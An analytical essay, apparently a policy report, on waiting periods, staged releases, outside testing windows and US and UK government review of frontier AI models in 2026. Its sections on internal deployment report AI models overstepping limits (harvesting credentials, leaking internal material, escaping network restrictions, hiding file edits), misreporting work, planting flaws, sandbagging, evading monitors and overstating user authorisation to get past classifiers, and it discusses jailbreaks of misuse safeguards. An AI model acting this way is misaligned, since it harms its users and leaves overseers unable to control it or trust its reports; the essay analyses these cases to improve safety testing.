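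Anthropic later loosened its threshold. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, Anthropic says it will allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. The change supports Anthropic's claim that the original bypass exposed only routine work, although the company was again judging its own safeguards.

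### Would a different order have caught it?

Anthropic could have waited for the UK institute to finish. Waiting would have given the company better evidence about the most serious known attack, but there is no sign that the institute would have found Amazon's technique. The company also knew before launch that its safeguards had weaknesses and had decided those weaknesses were acceptable.

A staged release of Fable 5 would have had a better chance of revealing the bypass before the public launch. Somebody at Amazon found it within three days of that launch, so a week's trial with large technology companies might have been enough. The delay would have been shorter than the 19 days between the order and the model's return. But Anthropic considered the finding minor, so it might have released the model anyway, and the government could still have objected.

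The disagreement was mainly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before it should stop a release. Anthropic has since proposed judging jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how much ability they add beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack they unlock
- how easily someone can turn them into a real attack
- how easily others can find them

If officials and the company had agreed on a standard like this before 9 June, and tested against it, the argument could have happened before the launch.

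No order of checks would have found every bypass. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone to find universal ones eventually. Public use also quickly exceeds any test. The public bounty represented roughly 1,000 hours of effort. If 1 in 100,000 of a model's 100 million users spent an hour attacking it on the first day, they would match that total.

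A release condition that requires zero bypasses would never be met. The condition has to be measurable, such as how many days experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The developer also needs a way to detect and repair failures after release. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. After the suspension, it invited researchers to report new jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

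### Holding a model back or restricting it

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation on AI safety and described steps the company had already taken. One was a pause in "the general release of new frontier models". According to the passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

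As worded, the pause covers only the general release of new models, which is narrower than some headlines suggest. Customers can keep using existing models, and Anthropic can still offer a new one to vetted partners. Amodei said the pause had pushed back "some" launches. He tied its end to better classifiers rather than a date, making it a condition of release.

Anthropic had released two models only three weeks earlier. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post critical of the company, dates the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November and says that only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2. The two announcements would be consistent if the pause began after that release, which is possible because Amodei described it as recent, or if it applies only to models more capable than Fable 5.2.

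The pause is also separate from a delay of at least six weeks in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. Johnson treats the two as one delay. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training mainly to have time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. In the essay, the CEO also announced a 14-day wait before new models can help with certain research. Customers can't tell from any of these delays when the classifiers will be ready.

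In August, Anthropic had said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's later decision suggests that the classifiers were no longer adequate for more capable models, although the passage Johnson quotes gives no test results.

OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-6 Astra, although it had classified the model's cyber abilities as Critical. On 3 September, it began giving access to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow over the next few days, according to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

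The UK institute tested Astra without its cyber classifiers, and the results show why those restrictions matter. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that a pre-release version attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2% of simulated runs, although nobody had asked it to. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. A classifier built to spot malicious users may not be enough to prevent this behaviour, because the user's request can be innocent.

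Astra's release resembles that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with a restricted version for the public and a less restricted one for trusted users. This lets millions of people use a model for ordinary work without waiting for its most dangerous abilities to be safe to share. But it works only if the classifier can stop the public from using those abilities. A developer that doubts its classifier can still serve trusted users, but it should hold back the public version, as Anthropic did in November.

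### An automated gate for customised models

People decided whether to release each of these models. When customers fine-tune a model for their own use, software can decide instead. Microsoft uses software this way for customers who fine-tune OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service.

According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, software first scans the customer's training data for harmful material, such as violent or hateful content, and rejects the job if it finds too much. After training, it runs simulated conversations with the new model and measures how often the model gives harmful answers. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model.

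This is a good order because the check that needs fewer resources comes first, and the second can catch damage to the model's safety training that a scan of the data would miss.

Automation suits this task because a cloud provider can't convene a committee for every customer's model, and these models usually reach far fewer people than a new frontier model. The gate can also block a failing model automatically, so nobody has to step in to cancel the launch. But it tests for a fixed list of harms, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in a way that isn't on the list.

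## Holding a new model back inside the company

Misuse classifiers check what customers do with a model. The developer's staff usually start using it earlier, and they may keep using it even if the company never releases it. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

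Problems that start inside a developer can also spread to its later models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview system card, lists six ways a misaligned model could do serious harm from inside the company. They include weakening safety research, hiding flaws in code and corrupting the training data of future models.

### The 24-hour hold

With earlier models, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot as soon as it judged from tests during training that the snapshot was ready. Staff could then run early snapshots in agentic tools such as Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands, sometimes in an "auto mode" that doesn't ask a person to approve every step.

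Anthropic added a 24-hour hold in February 2026 because Mythos Preview had improved so much during training. During the hold, Anthropic blocked the first usable version from agentic tools and gave access only to a small testing group. The company wanted to be confident that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems.

Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) then ran about a dozen quick assessments at the same time, including these eight:

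| Assessment | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A large automated audit, in which another model invents scenarios and plays the user | Bad behaviour across many situations |
| The same kind of audit with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed | Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test |
| Tests of skills for evading safeguards | Whether the model could get past monitoring |
| Checks for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly | Hidden dangerous abilities |
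| Tests of reasoning without written steps | How much the model can plan without leaving a record |
| A replay of a week of real coding requests from staff | Behaviour in ordinary internal work |
| A review of recent reinforcement learning | Bad habits from training |
| Red-teaming by security specialists | Willingness to steal the model's weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys |

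The team combined its findings into a single recommendation. Research leaders reviewed it and then lifted the block.

The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys when red-teamers pressured it. In one case, it told the user about a malicious instruction from the developer's side of the conversation instead of following it.

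The model also showed warning signs. It was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't, and it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs for difficult math problems. Its skill made these deceptions harder to spot, though the team could still detect them.

### What the team missed

The most concerning behaviour appeared only after the block had ended, when staff were using the model and automated monitoring was checking its work. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions. In some of them, the model:

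- searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials for messaging services and source code
- posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes
- stopped every user's evaluations of a certain kind when a researcher had asked it to stop one
- edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the change history.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was using unacceptable means to try to finish the tasks people had given it and had no separate hidden goal, so the team's main conclusion may have been correct. But a model doesn't need a hidden goal to leak a password, and the company admits it didn't know how risky these early versions were when it first let staff use them.

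It gives three reasons why the assessments fell short. The automated auditor could not easily simulate the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred. Because only a few people had access, the model was used in a narrower range of situations. Having only 24 hours encouraged the team to concentrate on the most obvious failures. In a later review, the company also concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot to fix technical problems in advance.

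In training, the model had already got around network restrictions to download useful data in about 0.01% of episodes, and had expanded its access after being blocked in about 0.2%. Anthropic had noticed related behaviour but couldn't tell whether it would carry over to real work. It could still have given the model fewer permissions in its first weeks, which would have limited any damage.

### Later models

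Anthropic still thought the hold had been worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models, but it isn't clear whether it did. The contents pages of the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 list no section on a check before internal use. The company may have repeated the check without giving it its own section.

Both cards describe monitoring of internal use, which found similar problems in each model. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. In at least one case, several agents sharing resources used aggressive tactics against one another to finish their mathematical problems. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

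There is some evidence of a longer hold. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report of 30 November carried by The Straits Times, says the company had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, but doesn't name the model or say how long the delay was.

### Why a short test misses rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of its responses, and whether it does so in one response has no bearing on the next. The chance that *n* responses include no misbehaviour is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, testers need enough responses to bring this down to 5%, which takes about 3/*r* responses. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.)

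During internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of *completions*, or individual responses. Clearly dishonest behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.0002%. In one example, early versions inserted security flaws into a program they were inspecting, then reported them as if they had been there all along. At rates of exactly 0.01% and 0.0002%, testers would need about 30,000 and 1.5 million completions, respectively, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Since both rates are upper limits, the numbers needed could be higher.

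The calculation depends on the number of samples, not hours. In the hypothetical example below, each person gets 200 completions a day.

| Who uses the model | Completions | Chance of seeing a 0.01% behaviour | Chance of seeing a 0.0002% behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 testers for 1 day | 6,000 | 45% | 1% |
| 30 testers for 14 days | 84,000 | Over 99.9% | 15% |
| 30 testers for 90 days | 540,000 | Over 99.9% | 66% |
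| 3,000 staff for 1 day | 600,000 | Over 99.9% | 70% |

One day of use by the whole company reveals slightly more about the rarer behaviour than 90 days of use by a small group. As Anthropic described, restricting access protects the company from the model but also prevents it from learning how the model behaves.

Automated tests can produce samples much faster. Getting 1.5 million in 24 hours means running 62,500 an hour, which is possible with enough computing power if the tasks are short. But the samples have to resemble real work. If a model searches for passwords only after it has spent hours on a task and its access has stopped working, a million short questions won't reveal the problem.

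Replaying real requests is more realistic but still imperfect, because the requests come from conversations with an older model. The new model might have taken the work in another direction after its first few steps.

Testers need fewer samples if they know what to look for. A red-teamer who sets up situations that make a behaviour 100 times more common needs about 300 samples instead of 30,000. Anthropic's auditor got Mythos Preview to break out of a restricted computer by asking it to try, and the model used the same technique it had used on its own in rare training episodes. This approach works poorly for behaviour nobody has thought of.

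A clean result also leaves considerable doubt. Anthropic's standard audit consists of 2,300 sessions. If these were random samples of ordinary use and none contained a certain behaviour, the company could be 95% confident only that the behaviour occurs in less than about 0.13% of sessions. Auditors deliberately create difficult situations, so the real audit is more informative, but nobody can say by how much.

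### What a wait adds to testing

If the number of samples is what matters, a developer could try to avoid waiting by buying more computers. That wouldn't help with everything.

Some tests are slow because the tasks in them take a long time. A model that needs three days to complete a project can't finish it in a 24-hour test, however many copies run in parallel. The uplift trials described earlier also take time because people have to do the work.

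People must also review what the monitors flag. Suppose an automated monitor checks 1.5 million completions and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Reviewers must then read about 1,500 false alarms, along with perhaps three real cases. At five minutes each, that is 125 hours of reading. Ten reviewers could finish the reading in two working days, but they would also need time to investigate the real cases and write a recommendation.

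Dissent also takes time, because someone who disagrees with the team's recommendation may need to find the relevant records, ask for another test and persuade colleagues that the result matters. OpenAI's testers only had an impression that the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off. Another week might have let them measure the problem, if someone had decided to use the time for that.

Waiting also makes repairs easier. Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training several times to reduce the behaviour it had seen in internal use, and it saw no misbehaviour as severe in the final version. Engineers who can make such a repair before staff depend on a model don't have to take a useful tool away from anyone. A finding is more likely to stop a deployment when stopping disrupts little work, so waiting raises *q* in the earlier formula.

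Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, which gives some idea of the work a company can do during a longer wait. According to The Straits Times, the delay let Anthropic assign more people to security work, and it repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. The number is impressive but hard to interpret, because it isn't broken down by severity and the company would have fixed some of the issues anyway.

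A waiting period brings these benefits only if someone uses it. Similarly, the blogger thezvi points out in a review of Amodei's November essay that the major developers already test their models before release, but that these tests don't necessarily have consequences.

### Releasing in stages

A company can release a model in stages instead of keeping everyone waiting. Software companies routinely update their services this way. Amazon's engineers run an update on a small part of the service before spreading it further, and they call this pause *bake time*. In Amazon's published account, the pause can depend on a minimum number of requests as well as a minimum time, and the system automatically restores the old version if an alarm goes off.

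The number of requests is the better measure for rare failures. Suppose a company's staff make 600,000 requests a day, and a new model tries to get around restrictions in 0.01% of them. If 1% of staff use the model first, they will make 30,000 requests in five days and see about three incidents. If everyone starts at once and it takes three days to notice the problem, there will be about 180 incidents.

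For a behaviour that occurs in 0.0002% of completions, the same small group would need 250 days to reach the required 1.5 million completions. A company is unlikely to wait that long at the first stage, so it has to widen access before it knows whether the behaviour exists, and rely on monitoring and limited permissions to contain any damage.

AI models are also harder than ordinary software to "bake", or run for a trial period before wider release. A faulty software update often causes error messages or slow pages, which a computer can count, but an AI agent that finds a forbidden shortcut may appear to be doing especially well. If an agent leaks a password, going back to the old version doesn't undo the leak.

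Anthropic released Mythos Preview in stages, first to its own staff and then to a small pilot group of outside customers. Internal monitoring found dozens of significant incidents, while Anthropic received no reports of serious alignment-related incidents from the pilot. The customers may have used the model too little, or in safer settings. They may also have missed incidents, since Anthropic acknowledges in its June card that it can monitor other organisations' use much less closely than its own.

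The lack of reports from partners was therefore weak evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic seems to have understood this, because it urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. A partner stage is more useful for learning about customers' needs, or about weaknesses in the safeguards that the developer's own staff wouldn't notice.

Inside a company, it makes sense to expand a new model's permissions in stages, along with its number of users. The model could begin by reading code and suggesting changes, then edit files in an isolated copy, and get access to the internet and real credentials only after enough monitored work. This would be slower than Anthropic's single block on agentic tools, but it would produce some realistic samples of the model's behavior before it could do much damage. The worst incidents might still appear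 only at the last stage, when the model has access to something worth stealing.

Long delays before *public* release also have a drawback. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* considers how they widen the gap between the models inside a company and those outside it. If a much stronger model then comes out all at once, society may be less prepared than if it had seen gradual improvements. But the post acknowledges that a large gap could give defenders an advantage against misuse if developers were disciplined enough to maintain it. Neither argument justifies deploying an untested model in a developer's own systems.

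### The 14-day wait

The 24-hour hold was meant to stop a new model from damaging Anthropic's systems. On 30 November 2026, the company announced another wait, this one to slow *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. When Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and other safety problems is exempt.

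Lotz reports that Amodei described the wait as experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit. The company may later lengthen the wait. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The speed limit is one of five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. He argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to handle the most dangerous period safely.

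He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. To see why, suppose it takes 180 days to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The second takes 90 days, the third 45, and so on. Now suppose nobody may start on the next model until the latest one has finished its wait.

| Wait after each model | Time to build the first six models | Time to build the next four |
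|---|---|---|
| None | 354 days | 5 days |
| 14 days | 424 days | 61 days |
| 60 days | 654 days | 245 days |
| 90 days | 804 days | 365 days |

Without a wait, four generations of models arrive in less than a week, leaving people no time to study any of them. A 14-day wait makes little difference at first but becomes the main limit on the pace of development once development is very fast. It allows at most 26 generations a year, compared with six for a 60-day wait and four for a 90-day wait.

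AI development doesn't work like this today. Amodei says current models can't build their successors without people, though they may be able to in the near future. The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from METR, which spent more than two months inside Anthropic. According to the blog Tech Trenches, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI, but most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

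At today's pace, the voluntary wait slows Anthropic's research only a little, because researchers can keep working with older models. If a new model lets them work 20% faster than the old one, they lose about 2.3 days of progress by going without it for 14 days, and would lose 15 days of progress in a 90-day wait.

A legally required wait would change more. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 84 and then 69 days apart. If those intervals roughly match the time between finished models, a 90-day wait would prevent each model from helping to improve the next one's capabilities. With a 60-day wait, each model could help only at the end of the next one's development.

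### Objections to the wait

The most practical objection, from the blog Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company is waiting. The blogger, who works with AI coding agents every day, notes that Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone will record which tasks used the new model or publish the record. He compares the rule to the written instructions he gives his own agents, one of which twice ignored an instruction in capital letters.

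This is a fair criticism of the rule as announced, but the problem has a technical solution. Anthropic could block the new model from the code and computers used for capabilities research, and log every exception. An evaluator working inside the company could inspect the log. The same blog concedes that Anthropic mentioned its pretraining delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay was real, though it provides none about the 14 days.

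The start of the wait needs a definition too. Developers keep training a model after the first usable snapshot, so a company could start counting from that snapshot and use a much newer version two weeks later. A strict rule would restart the wait after any change that makes the model substantially more capable. The phrase "advances the frontier" is also open to interpretation. Anthropic said in its August report, quoted by Axios, that Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company could reasonably argue for or against holding such a model back.

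The exemption for safety work is harder to fix. Anthropic decides which research counts as safety research, and many projects advance both safety and capabilities. A tool that finds errors in training data could make the next model both more honest and more capable. Better monitoring can reveal dangerous behaviour, but it also lets a company trust its agents with longer tasks. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, so staff may face this question constantly.

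Removing the exemption would be worse, since the new model might be the best tool for finding its own faults or repairing the company's security. The proposal by annawang discussed earlier allows a similar exception for emergencies, but only if an outside auditor authorises it. For ordinary safety work, a list of permitted projects written before the model is ready would leave less room for convenient decisions. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work the exemption covers.

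Critics also point to rivals who don't wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Amodei himself says that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic alone slows down, a company with no waiting period may be the first to have a model that builds its own successor.

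A 14-day wait is too short for this to be a strong objection. At 2.3 days of lost progress per model, Anthropic could hold back 38 models before using up a three-month lead. A voluntary 90-day wait would use up that lead after six models. This is a good reason to legally require a longer wait from every US frontier developer, as Amodei proposes.

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei puts six to 12 months behind at most. He replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as export controls on chips, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. thezvi agrees and thinks the US lead is even more secure than Amodei suggests. But waiting would sacrifice more progress as new models became more useful for research, and Amodei designed the wait for models that speed up research. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait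 would lose 45 days of progress, and four such waits would use up a six-month lead.

Some people object to the law because of who would control it. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and says the rules would favour companies that can afford many lawyers. Tech Trenches also argues that a newly listed company the size of Anthropic can afford the cost more easily than a small laboratory trying to catch up. The law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most small companies but still cover the few that are about to become serious competitors.

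A fixed wait gives a regulator less power than a gate would, because the developer can go ahead when the time is up, whatever officials think. But an agency that could keep extending the wait by 30 days would effectively have a veto, so a law would need to limit the number of extensions or require evidence for each one.

### Safety cases before training

A waiting period after training can't prevent harm during training. Mythos Preview had already got around network restrictions before anyone considered giving it to staff, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's September proposal, described earlier, would require a check, ideally a safety case, before frontier training continues.

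A developer can write a persuasive safety case in a day and continue immediately, even if the argument is wrong. Adding a waiting period would make the developer less likely to proceed on a wrong argument. It would write its safety case before a training run, update it with what it learned from the run, and then give critics a fixed period to find mistakes before staff could use the model.

The sample-size calculation also applies to safety cases. Suppose a developer argues that a training run is safe because its agents almost never escape their isolated computers. If the true escape rate is one in a million and the next run will have 10 million episodes, the developer should expect ten escapes. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about 3 million episodes without an escape. The developer may not have that many, in which case the safety case would have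 to rely on other evidence, such as evidence that the isolation holds even when a model tries to break it.

OpenAI hasn't adopted Amodei's waiting period. On the day his essay appeared, the company published "People must remain in control of the future", a statement signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. A developer could sign it and still immediately use a new model to help develop its successor.

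## Time for outside testers and government review

Developers decide how long outside testers can examine a new model before its release. For most recent models with a published *testing window*, this period lasted between a few days and three weeks. Since June 2026, a US executive order has invited developers to give the government up to 30 days. Accepting is voluntary, and none of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union sets a fixed wait before release.

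### How long testers have had

The fullest list of testing windows is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the list calls for some caution, but it quotes a system card or an evaluator's report for most entries. The table below draws on it for models up to GPT-5.5 and adds two later Anthropic models. The UK AI Security Institute got no access to one of these, Mythos 5.1, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

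| Model | Tester | Testing window | Rough number of business days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's account, three weeks in METR's | 11–15 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
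| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Under 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days, on the final safeguards | 2–3 |
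| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | None | 0 |

METR had one week to test GPT-4.5, three for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from the same family, so its testing windows didn't steadily shrink. The UK institute's windows did get shorter, although the Fable 5 figure excludes any work the institute did before the safeguards were final. The US government's testing centre had about a week each with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

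These cases may not be typical. Many developers mention outside testing without saying how long it lasted, and a company that gave testers only two days has little reason to disclose that.

The time between the end of testing and release also matters. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had found a serious fault, OpenAI would have had six days to understand it, repair it and test the repair, or postpone the launch. A testing window that ends two weeks before launch is therefore more useful than one of the same length that ends the night before.

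Short windows limit testing more than their length suggests, because some of the work takes the same time however long the window is. If a team needs two days to connect its tools to a new model and two more to write up its findings, a 7-day window leaves three days for testing and a 14-day window leaves ten. Doubling the window therefore more than triples the testing time. With a 3-day window, the team can only rerun tests it already has and report informally.

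### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, needed more than existing tests. Anthropic gave it one snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest.

According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no blatant misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Good behaviour from a model that may have detected a test is weak evidence of how it will behave at other times. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it thought learning more would require substantial new experiments that would take significant time to develop.

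The outside tester's refusal to give a verdict was more useful than a reassuring report would have been, since readers might have taken a clean result from a suspicious model at face value. Anthropic then released the model without the result it had asked for. The release may still have been reasonable, because Anthropic had plenty of other evidence, including its own alignment tests. But if a model can be released without delay when an outside test ends without a verdict, passing that test is not a condition of release.

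A longer window would probably have helped here only if Apollo had known how to build a test that the model wouldn't recognise, and nobody has a method for that.

### Twenty business days

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU AI Act, says that giving testers at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems".

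AEF-1 and the Code both give a figure of 20 days, but they apply it differently. AEF-1 ties the figure to novelty, so two weeks could be enough for a variant of a familiar model. The Code applies it to most evaluations, whether or not the model is of a new kind. "Appropriate" is also a weaker word than "necessary", and neither text guarantees that 20 days will be enough.

The recommended 20 business days is four calendar weeks, longer than any window in the table. GPT-5 came closest. METR got access 20 business days before the release, but its evaluation took only about 15 business days. The UK institute had three days with Opus 4.6, 15% of the recommended time.

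A developer can meet the standard without delaying a launch by four weeks if it uses a mixed schedule, such as giving testers 15 days with an early snapshot and five with the final model. This is a good compromise for tests that take a long time to build, because testers can finish building them before the final model arrives.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving evaluators just days to test its models. OpenAI disagreed that less time meant worse testing. It said that automation and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

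Automation is a reasonable justification for shorter testing windows when software can run and score the tests. If a team once needed two weeks to test a model on a thousand biology questions and now needs an afternoon, that test no longer requires two weeks. But automation is a weak justification for giving less time to expert red-teaming or to new experiments of the kind Apollo wanted to develop. Four months later, OpenAI allowed a longer window for GPT-5, which suggests that it could find more time when it chose to.

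### What the US order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review in four steps:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark for cyber abilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.
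2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking, even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

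"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that hands over a model for two days has still taken part. Without a minimum length, the review isn't a waiting period as defined earlier. It also isn't a gate, because the model doesn't have to pass anything. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

The 30 days also come before the release to partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that general release usually follows the partner stage, so the public may wait longer. If the government used all 30 days and partners then had the model for three weeks, the public would get it after 51 days.

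According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14. Trump cancelled a planned signing on 21 May, saying the order could weaken America's advantage in AI. The signed version gave the government 30 days.

Reports disagree about whether the 90-day review would have been compulsory. The Next Web describes the review in the draft as mandatory. But BGR lists only two notable differences between the draft and the final order: the number of days and a role for the Commerce Secretary. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. A change from compulsory to voluntary review would have been hard to miss, so the review in the draft was probably voluntary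 too.

### How the review has worked

Government testing began before the order. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

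OpenAI offered its next major model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a limited preview before launching it publicly on 9 July. The launch came 37 days after Trump signed the order, while agencies were still designing the review, so it shows that a developer was willing to release in stages but not how the finished procedure works.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the procedure. It didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the procedure was still secret in September, and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether they took part.

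Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". He didn't say how long the review took or whether it changed anything, so outsiders can't tell whether it delayed the model, improved its safeguards or found nothing.

There are good reasons to keep a benchmark of hacking skills classified, since a published one could guide attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. These reasons don't apply to the rules about timing, because publishing how many days the government had with each model wouldn't help a hacker.

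Secrecy also favours companies that already know the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the procedure, which officials previewed largely without open-source developers. Leaving these developers out is also a mistake for safety, because nobody can recall published weights.

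#### The order of two governments' tests

In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan cites a senior official who told Politico that the aim is to secure American systems before partners get access. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to add others.

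The request puts two tests in sequence that could run at the same time. If the US review takes 30 days and the UK institute then takes the recommended 20 business days (28 calendar days), the two take 58 days, instead of the 30 they would take if run together. A company that planned to launch after 45 days would leave the UK testers 15 calendar days, or none if it launched as soon as the US review ended.

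Securing American networks first is useful, because a model that finds flaws in government systems is less dangerous once officials have repaired them. But the UK institute is also a tester, and a tester that starts later is more likely to report a fault after the release. The institute found the most worrying jailbreak of Fable 5 before that model launched. The two governments could get the same protection by giving the institute access under strict security terms on the first day.

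The American testers also have fewer people available. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press report carried by HeadTopics, puts the Commerce Department center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The American center had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. The NSA, which decides which models the order covers, has far greater resources, but its expertise is in security and doesn't cover every danger a model may pose.

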